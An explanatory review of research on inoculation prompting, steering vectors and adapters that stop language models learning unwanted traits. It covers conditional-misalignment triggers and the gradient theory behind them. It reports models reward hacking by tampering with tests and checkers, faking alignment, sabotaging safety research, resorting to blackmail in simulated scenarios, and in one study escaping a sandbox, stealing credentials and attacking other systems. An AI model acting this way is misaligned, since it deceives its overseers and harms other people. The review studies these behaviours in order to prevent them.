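The first version removes the part of the gradient along the evil vector. The other two keep the size of that part but fix its direction, one always away from evil and the other always towards it. The table gives evil scores after one pass through the evil data.

| Aid during training | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Evil component removed |
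|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Vector at intensity 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Three requests | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient away from evil was enough by itself to protect the model almost completely. Forcing it towards evil produced an evil score of 97.7 even on harmless training data. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect on an unprotected model. So the direction of the gradient along the evil vector can determine whether the model learns the trait.

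However, removing the push towards evil without reversing it left the score at 89.6, so the model could evidently learn to be evil without any direct push along this vector. This is a problem for any account in which inoculation prompting works by cancelling that push. The requests did bring the push close to zero, but setting it to exactly zero without the requests gave no protection, and removing it while they were in place left their protection intact. The requests therefore protect the model mostly through their effects in other directions.

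Steering depends on the evil direction more, but not entirely. Removing the component raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, still less than half the unprotected level. At most 8 per cent of steering's change to the gradient, measured by squared size, lay along the evil vector.

The trained models' activations also suggest that the evil direction is only part of the explanation. Training with steering moved the model's activations away from evil along this direction, yet its evil score rose from 0 to 33.3.

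Grant and colleagues also tried to imitate the requests with vectors. They measured the average change in activations that the requests caused at each layer, then added those changes during training in place of the requests. These vectors protected the model well, leaving an evil score of 13.0. But the gradients they produced were less similar to the gradients produced by the requests (average cosine 0.428) than the unprotected model's gradients were (0.665). Adding the changes at every layer may exaggerate them, because a change at an early layer carries through to later ones. The test therefore rules out this particular imitation but not every explanation based on activations.

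Forcing the gradients towards evil made many answers incoherent, even after one pass. Forcing them away from it for three passes moved the activations so far that the model wrote gibberish, as it did after training with a steering vector at intensity 100. These experiments therefore show the direction of the effect but can't reproduce a full training run.

Longer training also weakened the protection from the requests. In the run with capitalised answers, the model trained with three requests was 9 per cent as evil as the unprotected model after one pass and 35 per cent as evil after three. The one-weight model predicts this kind of fading. The trained model's use of capitals also rose, from 9 to 51 per cent of the unprotected level, so the requests had worked partly by delaying everything the model learned from these answers.

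### When the model already has the trait

A model that gives evil answers by default makes few prediction errors on evil data, so asking it to be evil should barely reduce those errors. A steering vector that makes the model more evil than the data should still work, because it introduces new errors.

To test this, Grant and colleagues first trained a model with no protection until its evil score was 91.7, then trained it again on the same data. With no aid in the second round, the score ended at 91.4. It ended 61.0 points lower than that with steering at intensity 2, but only 0.7 points lower with the three requests. No set of one to ten requests lowered it by more than 1.6 points, although a single request had prevented almost all the learning in a model not yet trained on the data.

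Steering left the model with about the same evil score whether or not it already had the trait. At each intensity the team tried in both cases, steering lowered the evil model's score by an amount within 2.8 points of the increase it prevented in the fresh model. The one-weight model trained on mixed data likewise settles at the same point wherever it starts.

Requests sometimes helped against an existing trait. In a model with a milder evil score of 34.3, further training with a single request lowered the score to 25.5 on average over six requests, compared with 30.3 after further training with no aid. Steering lowered it to 2.1. Requests helped more in models that had received less of the earlier training. Grant and colleagues suggest that a request's effect is limited by how much of the loss it can still remove. These results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it.

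### Predicting success, and failing on hallucination

Developers could use the cosine to check a vector before training, since it requires no fine-tuning. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would reduce flattery more than the flattery vector would reduce evil. With the evil vector in place, training on flattering answers pushed the model away from flattery, but with the flattery vector in place, training on evil answers still pushed it slightly towards evil. After training, the evil vector at intensity 5 had reduced flattery from 94.1 to 59.2, while the flattery vector at the same intensity had reduced evil only from 91.7 to 81.4.

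The team repeated the basic measurements with six other traits and, for evil, three other models. Steering reduced the trait in every case and completely blocked pirate speech, Spanish and capitals in Qwen2.5-7B. But a larger change in the cosine did not mean better protection. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering strongly reversed the push towards evil but still left an evil score of 55.8. A single request changed the cosine much less and left a score of 0.9.

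The clearest failure was on hallucination. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering at intensity 9 reversed the gradient by a wide margin but reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, while two requests reduced it to 60.7. In Qwen3-4B, a slightly different version of the measurement showed that training pushed even the unprotected model away from the hallucination vector, so there was no push toward it for steering to reverse. Steering left the score at 98.5, compared with 99.2 for the unprotected model, whereas requests reduced it to 56.3. The unprotected model learned to hallucinate even though training pushed it away from the vector, so the vector must have missed much of what the model was learning.

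Finding a suitable vector can also be difficult. Qwen3-4B refused to be evil in all 1,000 of the answers that Grant and colleagues collected, so the difference between the two averages mostly distinguished refusals from ordinary answers, and the resulting vector gave no protection. They got a working vector by running Qwen3-4B on evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B. Intensity also matters. Riché and colleagues, who averaged the vectors from five pairs of prompts, found that an intensity of 5 worked better than 1.

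*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* also found that steering did little against hallucination. At intensity 3, hallucination scores were still 77 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, 95 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 70 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. Chen and Arditi's steering did succeed in the experiment with new facts, but the training data there were true, and hallucination was only a side effect of learning them. They also steered at every layer, whereas the later experiments steered at one.

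The same vector had a much larger effect on how the models responded to harmful requests. Training on hallucinated answers without steering had weakened their refusals, and attacks from a standard safety test succeeded 72 per cent of the time against Qwen2.5-7B. Steering at intensity 3 reduced this to 4 per cent. It also reduced the success rate from 61 to 22 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91 to 6 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B.

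Steering against flattery had smaller and less consistent effects. In Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one test, but the score for harmful answers on another fell from 67 to 61. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. General knowledge scores barely changed in any of these experiments, so developers who checked only general knowledge and the target trait would have missed the changes in refusal.

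## Whether the behaviour is absent or tied to a cue

Most experiments so far count a trait as prevented if the model rarely shows it after developers remove the aid. A model could also pass this test if it had learned to show the trait only when the aid is present.

The formula for how training on one example changes a model's output on another allows both explanations. The change on ordinary prompts could be small because the error under the aid is small, or because the aided prompt has little in common with them.

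### What each explanation predicts

| Test | If the request leaves little to learn | If the model ties the trait to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant prompt, then remove it | No protection | Protection, against wanted and unwanted traits alike |
| Train with many rewordings of the request | Protection remains, if each rewording brings out the trait | Protection weakens, and both traits return |
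| Test with a prompt that resembles the training prompt | No more of the trait than the original model shows under that prompt | The trait returns |

None of these tests is clean. Rewordings of a request still share a meaning, and a model could tie the trait to the meaning instead of the words. Bringing the trait back with the original request also proves little, because the request may have brought it out before training too. Riché and colleagues therefore define the strength of a trigger as the extra effect that a prompt $P$ has on the trained model:

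$$\big[T_{\text{trained}}(P) - T_{\text{trained}}(N)\big] - \big[T_{\text{original}}(P) - T_{\text{original}}(N)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the level of the trait and $N$ is the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant." Suppose a request for malice raises the rate of malicious answers from 0 to 40 per cent in the original model, and from 1 to 50 per cent in the trained one. The trigger's strength is then only 9 points, even though half of the trained model's answers are malicious when the prompt requests malice.

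### Irrelevant and reworded prompts

Riché and Warncke (2026), who later helped develop inoculation adapters, re-ran seven setups from the two original papers on inoculation prompting. They trained models with a fixed request for the unwanted trait, with many rewordings of that request (usually thousands), and with irrelevant prompts such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." The table gives their own ratings of the evidence for three effects.

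| Setup | Irrelevant prompts suppress some traits | The fixed request suppresses both traits | Rewording restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish in capitals | None | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
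| Code that passes only the visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Abusive but persuasive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

In the setups that paired two styles, the model learned little playfulness but also little French when every prompt contained the same request for playfulness. Rewording the request restored most of the French and only slightly increased the playfulness, which is the result developers would want. But in most of the other setups, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it completely removed the protection against emergent misalignment.

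Models trained on insecure code or reward hacking under Qwen's default system prompt were clearly less misaligned when tested under "You are a helpful assistant." than models trained and tested under the same prompt, even though both prompts are bland. Part of the apparent benefit of any training prompt may therefore come from testing with a different one.

The cue explanation doesn't fit all the results. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over more strongly to new questions, which neither explanation predicts. Some of the requests also described everything the data taught, for example by asking directly for insecure code. Riché and Warncke treat these as a separate problem because such a request can stop the model from learning anything, but the gradient argument predicts this effect when a prompt accounts for the whole training answer.

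Each of their data points comes from a single training run, their models were fairly weak, and their tests of misalignment differed from the original ones. They could not determine how much of the protection came from cues, but they still believe inoculation prompting, when it works well, mainly acts on the unwanted trait.

Irrelevant prompts had less effect in other controls. Neutral prompts gave almost no protection in Grant and colleagues' experiments, and the placebo Tan and colleagues tried on insecure code gave none.

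In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token for a special "quarantine" mode and trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about AI systems that misbehave in this mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with system prompts that placed it in the mode, and tested it without those prompts. A control model had the same system prompts but had never seen the documents, which kept the wording almost the same and changed only its meaning to the model.

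The model that had read the documents gave risky advice on new questions 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the control. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17 and 41 per cent. The control was no safer than a model fine-tuned without any system prompt, so including an unfamiliar phrase in every training prompt was not enough to tie the harmful behaviour to that phrase.

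In the same study, ordinary inoculation prompting with 64 rewordings of the request worked at least as well as the new token. So rewording doesn't always remove the protection, although 64 versions are far fewer than the thousands Riché and Warncke used. The results for the token did not replicate reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

The strongest evidence for the cue explanation comes from changing the test prompt. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with a prompt that requested malice. They found that the system prompt "You write secure code" could make these models misaligned again, even though it requests neither malice nor bad code. They suggest that inoculated models may learn to show the trait only when some trigger is present.

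In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues looked for such triggers systematically. They started with models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. These models had seemed safe in earlier work. GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the same questions appeared in a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent. With the same message, models trained on secure code had a misalignment rate close to zero.

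In the GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with a request for malice, harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" triggered misaligned answers. A prompt encouraging the model to be politically incorrect led to especially high rates of them. None of these prompts had this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code, so the original model's response to them can't explain the misaligned answers.

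#### A persona behind a request

The most extreme case mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 whose answers match facts about Adolf Hitler's life and tastes, such as a preference for Wagner. The questions in those 90 examples each request a distinctive answer format. After ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question requested that format.

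Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten gave Hitler as their identity at most 1 per cent of the time when tested without a system prompt. The rate was nearly 100 per cent when the training prompt was restored, far higher than in models trained without a protective prompt. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across training runs.

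Small errors alone don't easily explain this result. The training prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so the original model presumably still had a lot to learn about answering as him. The models did learn it, but mostly in connection with the prompt. A different training prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, worked better, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back.

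Broad misalignment changed much less than the name did. The protected models gave misaligned answers 6 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 13 per cent with the training prompt, compared with 11 per cent for unprotected models.

#### Smaller errors leave weaker triggers

The gradient argument does help explain how strong the triggers are. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a system prompt that asked for them. In one version, GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under that prompt. In the other, Qwen3-32B had written them, which made them harder for GPT-4.1 to predict. When the team tested the models with the training prompt, 11.6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned in the first version and 21.6 per cent in the second. Prompts that only resembled the request, or that asked for right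 answers, had no effect on the model trained on its own answers.

In a wider comparison using DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training data. We would expect this if small errors limit everything the model learns, including behaviour it shows only in response to a cue. But training a model on its own answers doesn't reliably reduce conditional misalignment, since it did not do so substantially in Qwen3-32B.

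Training on written-out reasoning also seemed to help. With the training prompt in place, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4 per cent of the time after training on answers written without reasoning, and 3.1 per cent after training on answers that included it. The team suggests that the reasoning gives a harmless explanation for the wrong answer. However, training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted gave a rate of 6.3 per cent, so most of the improvement came from something else.

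Conditional misalignment can arise without a training-time aid. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the data, less than 0.4 per cent of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string. Fine-tuning can evidently tie a behaviour to a context when the two occur together in the training data, and a fixed request on every bad example provides another such context.

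### Similar activations matter more than similar words

It is hard to guess which prompts will act as triggers, since "You write secure code" has little in common with "You are a malicious, evil assistant." *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tests whether the model's activations predict triggers better than the prompts' wording does. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. They also trained models on capitalised answers in other languages, using a prompt that asked for capitals.

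They tested the models under a range of system prompts. For each prompt, they used cosine similarity to compare the activations at the last token before the answer with the average activations over the training prompts. As an alternative measure, they used a separate text-embedding model to compare the prompt's wording with the training request.

| Behaviour and model | Rank correlation using activations | Rank correlation using wording |
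|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations for capitals make sense because an instruction *not* to use capitals is worded very much like the training request, but the model can represent it quite differently.

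These results fit the earlier calculation for a single layer, since cosine similarity is the dot product $\tilde{x}\cdot x$ divided by the lengths of both vectors. The model should therefore show more of what it learned when a test prompt produces activations similar to those in training.

The evidence is only correlational, though, and the team counted how often each behaviour appeared without subtracting the original model's rate. The 7-billion-parameter models were misaligned 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent with the training request. Some of that increase would occur in any model that obeys a request for malice. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small study by Joseph Bejjani with the same ambiguity, in which the requests that best protected a Llama model were also the strongest triggers afterwards. A powerful request also brings out the behaviour in the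 original model, so this result is consistent with both explanations.

### How both explanations can hold

The one-weight model of an aid had no way to learn a response to the aid itself. Suppose we add a second weight, $u$, which acts only when the training prompt is present. During training, the probability of the behaviour is

$$p = \sigma(w + a + u)$$

and without the prompt it is $\sigma(w)$. As before, $w$ starts at −3 and every example shows the behaviour. The effect of the prompt on the original model, $a$, is 6 for a strong request and 0 for an irrelevant prompt. The new weight starts at 0 and learns $r$ times as fast as $w$. Writing $z$ for $w + a + u$, the solution becomes

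$$z + e^{z} = z_0 + e^{z_0} + (1+r)\,t$$

and $w$ receives a share $1/(1+r)$ of the total change in $z$. If we measure the trait by its log-odds, this share is the $k$ in the linear model of inoculation prompting. The table gives the probability of the behaviour after training, tested without the prompt, with $r = 9$ wherever the model can learn the cue.

| Training prompt | Time 10 | Time 100 | Time 1,000 |
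|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Irrelevant prompt, cue learned | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Request, no cue learned | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Request, cue learned | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With an irrelevant prompt, the model starts with a large error, but $u$ grows quickly and removes most of it, leaving little error to change $w$. Linking the behaviour to the cue therefore reduces how much the model learns it in general. Without the prompt, the model seems well protected, but it shows the behaviour almost every time the prompt returns.

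With a request, the error is small from the start, which is enough to protect the model early in training. Later, these small errors would have added up, but most of their effect becomes tied to the cue. The two explanations are compatible in this model because each accounts for protection at a different stage of training.

The value of 9 is arbitrary, and it is probably much too high for an irrelevant prompt, because placebo prompts usually provide little protection. Riché and Warncke suggest why it might be higher for a request. A model already connects a request for playfulness with playful answers, so training only has to strengthen that link. It has no such link between the planet Venus and playfulness, or between the request for playfulness and French. The unwanted trait would therefore become tied to the request sooner than the wanted one, as the developers intend. They offer only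 preliminary support for this idea, but it would explain why a prompt's content matters even if much of its effect comes from its acting as a cue.

### Showing the model where the behaviour doesn't belong

If every training example contains the same request, the data don't show which traits should appear without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by adding the request to only part of the data. Their method, stratified inoculation prompting, needs a small set of examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one.

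In the team's main experiments, clean examples made up 5 per cent of the data. They repeated these examples until they filled 25 per cent of the training run, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. Some prompts were neutral or irrelevant, and others asked for the opposite behaviour or told the model to reject the request. The remaining examples kept the usual request.

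They then tested the models under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including negations of the request and prompts that share its keywords or sentence structure. The table gives the average level of the trait, which they call leakage, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is for models trained entirely on clean examples.

| Unwanted trait | Request on every example | Stratified | Clean data only |
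|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Capitals | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5 to 12.6 per cent with the financial advice, from 11.0 to 2.1 per cent with the sports advice and from 29.3 to 10.6 per cent with the medical advice. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait than when every example included the request. The main exception was the financial setup, where use of technical terms fell by 7.8 points.

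Cues may not explain all of the high leakage in the first column. Riché and colleagues used the same request for reckless financial advice with the same model family, and found that such requests often failed to bring out the harmful behaviour before training. When a request fails in this way, the errors remain large, so the gradient argument also predicts poor protection.

Repeating the clean examples accounts for only part of the improvement. When the team repeated them as often but kept the request on every example, leakage was higher than with the stratified method, and the models retained less of the wanted trait. Giving all the clean examples the same neutral prompt helped on average, but using varied prompts reduced leakage further.

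Developers could also discard the mixed data and train only on the small clean set. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues did this for the same number of steps, leakage was lower than with the stratified method (0.05 against 0.12, on a scale where 1 means no protection). But the models learned less of the wanted trait (0.91 against 0.97), and in the financial setup the team had to reject 287 of 600 answers as corrupted. Compared with training on clean data alone, keeping the mixed data therefore helps the model learn the wanted trait but does not reduce leakage.

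If bad examples are mistakenly sorted into the clean set, the model learns the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Adding the request to clean examples by mistake does little harm. An earlier post by the team, also called *Don't Inoculate Everything*, recommends using the request on every example that might be bad. The experiments used artificial data in which the team knew which examples were clean, so they don't show how well an imperfect classifier would sort the data.

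Stratified training doesn't remove the original trigger. In the experiment with capitals, answers were 90.6 per cent upper case under the exact training request, but only 14.0 per cent under other direct requests for capitals. The model had tied the trait closely to the wording of the training request.

Also adding the request to some clean examples weakened the trigger, roughly in proportion to the number of those examples. The team also trained models to require a password along with the request, so that a developer could delete the password from users' messages. The models showed much less of the trait with wrong or altered passwords than with the correct one.

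### Triggers after training with an adapter

A removable adapter should leave fewer triggers than a prompt because users can't reattach it by typing. Riché and colleagues checked this in three setups, one with capitals and two with dangerous sports advice. They compared models trained with requests to models trained with adapters, testing both on prompts that negated the request, copied its structure, used its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. One prompt for the sports setups described an assistant at an adventure sports shop.

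The models trained with requests showed the unwanted trait under prompts of all these kinds. The team found no new triggers with the plain adapter. Its use of capitals rose slightly under prompts that mentioned them, but the original model showed the same increase. The gated adapter left some weak triggers, and the complementary-gated adapter left clearer ones, though much weaker than those left by requests. Adapters that retained more of the wanted trait also leaked more of the unwanted one.

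Handwritten prompts can miss triggers that nobody thought of, so the team also used an automated auditor called Petri in the two sports setups. Petri held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The team then tested every model on the 50 most harmful prompts from each. These prompts did not significantly raise misalignment above the original model's level in models trained with the plain or gated adapter. Riché and colleagues consider this weak evidence because Petri could also have missed triggers.

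Direct requests still elicited the unwanted trait after training with any of the adapters and, to a lesser extent, in models trained only on safe data. The team suspects that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals regardless of the method. If so, these results are weak evidence about what the adapters prevented.

The plain adapter may also act as a cue, since the wanted trait seems to have depended partly on it. The unwanted trait could depend on it too, but neither the team nor the auditor found a prompt that reproduced the adapter's effect.

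## When the behaviour is rewarded, not imitated

In most of the experiments so far, the model learned to imitate answers from a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. Whether the model learns to cheat depends on how much reward cheating gets compared with the alternatives, as well as on how well the model predicts cheating.

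### A second way to get no update

Let $\pi(o\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives output $o$ to prompt $x$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two kinds of loss side by side:

$$L_{\text{imitation}} = -\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\text{data}}\big[\log \pi(o\mid x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{reward}} = -\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi}\big[A(x,o)\,\log \pi(o\mid x)\big]$$

The outputs in the second loss come from the model itself. $A$ is the advantage, which is the output's reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. For a single token, plain gradient descent gives the same formula as before with one extra factor:

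$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,A\,J^\top (p - y)$$

Here $y$ marks the token the model produced. The update is now zero if either the error or the advantage is zero. Suppose a model cheats on every exercise and cheating always earns a reward of 1. The baseline is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the weights don't change, even if the model's probability was spread over several ways of wording each cheat.

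Now suppose the model cheats 95 per cent of the time, and its honest attempts always earn 0 because the exercises are too hard for it. The baseline is 0.95, so a cheat has an advantage of 0.05 and an honest attempt has an advantage of −0.95. Both push the model towards more cheating. If $p$ is the probability of cheating and $D$ is the difference in reward, the average push on the score for cheating is

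$$p\,(1-p)\,D$$

In reinforcement learning, the average first step is proportional to the chance that the model cheats times the chance that it doesn't. This product is 0.0475 whether the model cheats 95 per cent of the time or 5 per cent. A request that raises cheating from 5 to 95 per cent would therefore leave the average first step unchanged, whereas it would make the first step of imitation 19 times smaller.

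The one-weight model shows what happens after that. With $z = w + a$ as before, gradient flow gives

$$2z + e^{z} - e^{-z} = 2z_0 + e^{z_0} - e^{-z_0} + D\,t$$

The table compares how long the model must train before it cheats half the time without the aid. The weight again starts at −3, and $D$ is 1.

| Strength of the aid | Initial probability of cheating with the aid | Time needed, imitation | Time needed, reinforcement learning |
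|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 22 | 26 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 386 | 389 |

Any aid slows imitation. In reinforcement learning, a weak aid speeds up learning, because the model cheats more often and so gets rewarded for it sooner. A strong aid still delays learning, but by a factor of 15 instead of about 100.

The delay is shorter still under GRPO, a widely used algorithm that also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. This enlarges the update when nearly all the outputs earn the same reward, much as Adam enlarges small gradients. In the toy model, the strongest aid then delays learning by less than a factor of four.

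### Permission to cheat

The gradient argument therefore gives developers less reason to expect that asking a model to cheat will stop it from learning to cheat in reinforcement learning. The best-known experiment found a different benefit of asking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training environments, which the models could pass by cheating. They could, for example, end the program before the tests ran or redefine equality so that every comparison returned true. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

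MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating generalised less to broader misalignment, which fell by 75 to 90 per cent, according to Riché and colleagues.

The update formula suggests how this could happen. Telling the model that cheating is acceptable doesn't change the reward for cheating, but it can change which changes to the weights make cheating more likely. In one version of the experiment, the ordinary prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. Under that prompt, a model can learn to cheat more by becoming more defiant in general. If the prompt permits cheating, the model doesn't need to become defiant to cheat more. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the harmful generalisation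 as a move from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This account is plausible, but the reduction in misalignment doesn't by itself show that it is right.

#### Two replications

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. The system prompt contained hints about two cheats, exiting early and returning the expected answers directly. In some runs it also included the statement that reward hacking "is considered aligned behavior in this case". They trained five models under each condition and tested them in simulated conversations and two office scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In the other, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules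 to gain influence.

Models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned, while those that learned to cheat with permission scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. A small prediction error can't easily explain this, since the models in both groups cheated almost all the time by the end of training.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They trained Olmo-7B six times with different additions to the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to a statement that cheating is misaligned. The model learned to cheat every time, soonest when they asked it to cheat and latest when they discouraged it. In the two office scenarios, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment.

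This is fairly weak evidence against the method. The team did only one run for each prompt, and cheating did not consistently make its models misaligned, so there was less for a prompt to prevent. The team also penalised models for moving away from the original model, and later found that misalignment was more common without this penalty. One of the team's suggestions is that open models may associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does, in which case permission to cheat would have less of an association to break.

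### Does the cheating itself go away?

A model could learn to cheat in training when the prompt permits it and still behave honestly once developers remove that permission. This happened in *Countdown-Code* (2026), where models solved arithmetic puzzles but could also alter the file that checked their answers. During training, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited this loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time when the prompt included a line saying that this would make the test pass. When the researchers removed the line, both models almost stopped cheating. The paper concludes that the cheating was conditional on the prompt, so the gradient argument can't fully explain this result.

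Other experiments found less protection. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained on coding tasks with inoculation prompting still cheated between 23 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the test prompt, and the results varied a lot between runs. A model trained without inoculation prompting cheated 49.8 per cent of the time under its training prompt.

*Steering RL Training* compares several protections against cheating in Qwen3-4B. The model had to solve difficult programming problems, but could pass by replacing the function that tested its solution. It almost never did this before training. After 200 training steps without protection, it cheated on about 79 per cent of new problems. With inoculation prompts, some runs ended with little cheating and others with nearly as much as without protection. The most protective prompt stated that the model's only objective was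 to pass the tests, and explained the loophole. This prompt also did the most damage to the model's ability to solve problems honestly.

Changing the reward worked better. When the researchers used an error-free checker to penalise every cheat, the model cheated about 0 per cent of the time and solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. With a checker that was 90 per cent accurate, the average rate of cheating was 15 per cent, because the model learned to cheat in one run. In that run, enough cheats escaped the penalty that cheating still received more reward than the average answer, so training reinforced it even though the checker caught most cheats.

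### Writing under one prompt, training under another

A prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to try it more often, as it did in Olmo-7B. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the answers are already written. Riché and colleagues list this shift in exploration among the known drawbacks of inoculation prompting. It is most serious when the model rarely cheats to begin with, because the prompt may then lead it to a cheat it would not otherwise have found.

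Azarbal and colleagues (2025) proposed a way round this called recontextualisation. As Africa and Holmes describe it, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and developers then train it on those answers under one that permits it. For example, the model might write a solution under the prompt "Do not tamper with the tests", then be trained on that solution under a prompt that allows tampering. The first prompt keeps cheating rare, and the second is meant to stop any remaining cheating from teaching the model to disobey. Wichers and colleagues report that Azarbal and colleagues reduced reward hacking by applying inoculation during reinforcement learning.

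The two-action example helps to separate these effects. Let $p_s$ be the probability of cheating under the prompt used for writing, and $p_t$ the probability under the prompt used for training. The advantages depend only on the answers written, so they are $(1-p_s)D$ for a cheat and $-p_sD$ for an honest attempt. The average push on the score for cheating is

$$p_s(1-p_s)D\,(1-p_t) + (1-p_s)\,p_sD\,p_t = p_s(1-p_s)D$$

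In this simple case, the training prompt has no effect on the push towards cheating, even if it makes the cheats more predictable during the update. Only the writing prompt can reduce the push. If it lowers cheating from 50 to 1 per cent, the push falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. In a real model, a permissive training prompt can still help by changing which weights the update affects.

### Use at Anthropic

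According to Africa and Holmes's summary of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, Anthropic used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training. It also used the method for Claude Mythos Preview, as a backup measure against misaligned generalisation.

Anthropic's main defence seems to be finding and repairing the environments that reward cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company undid three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacks and broken tasks. Some flawed environments still got through, sometimes because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

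To see what might happen without these checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 environments known to be vulnerable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It had never made such attacks before this training. It appeared aligned in tests that had no obvious grader, so ordinary checks could have missed the problem. One of the team recommends inoculation prompting alongside better environments and monitoring, to limit the harm from any cheating that remains. That role suits the method, which has been better at containing the effects of cheating than at preventing it.

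### Less forgetting when a model trains on its own answers

The gradient argument also implies that training a model on its own answers should harm its other abilities less than training it on answers from another source.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and with a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models by imitation and by reinforcement learning, then compared those that had learned the new task equally well. Scores on unrelated tests hardly changed after reinforcement learning but fell substantially after imitation, most of all in the models trained on mathematics.

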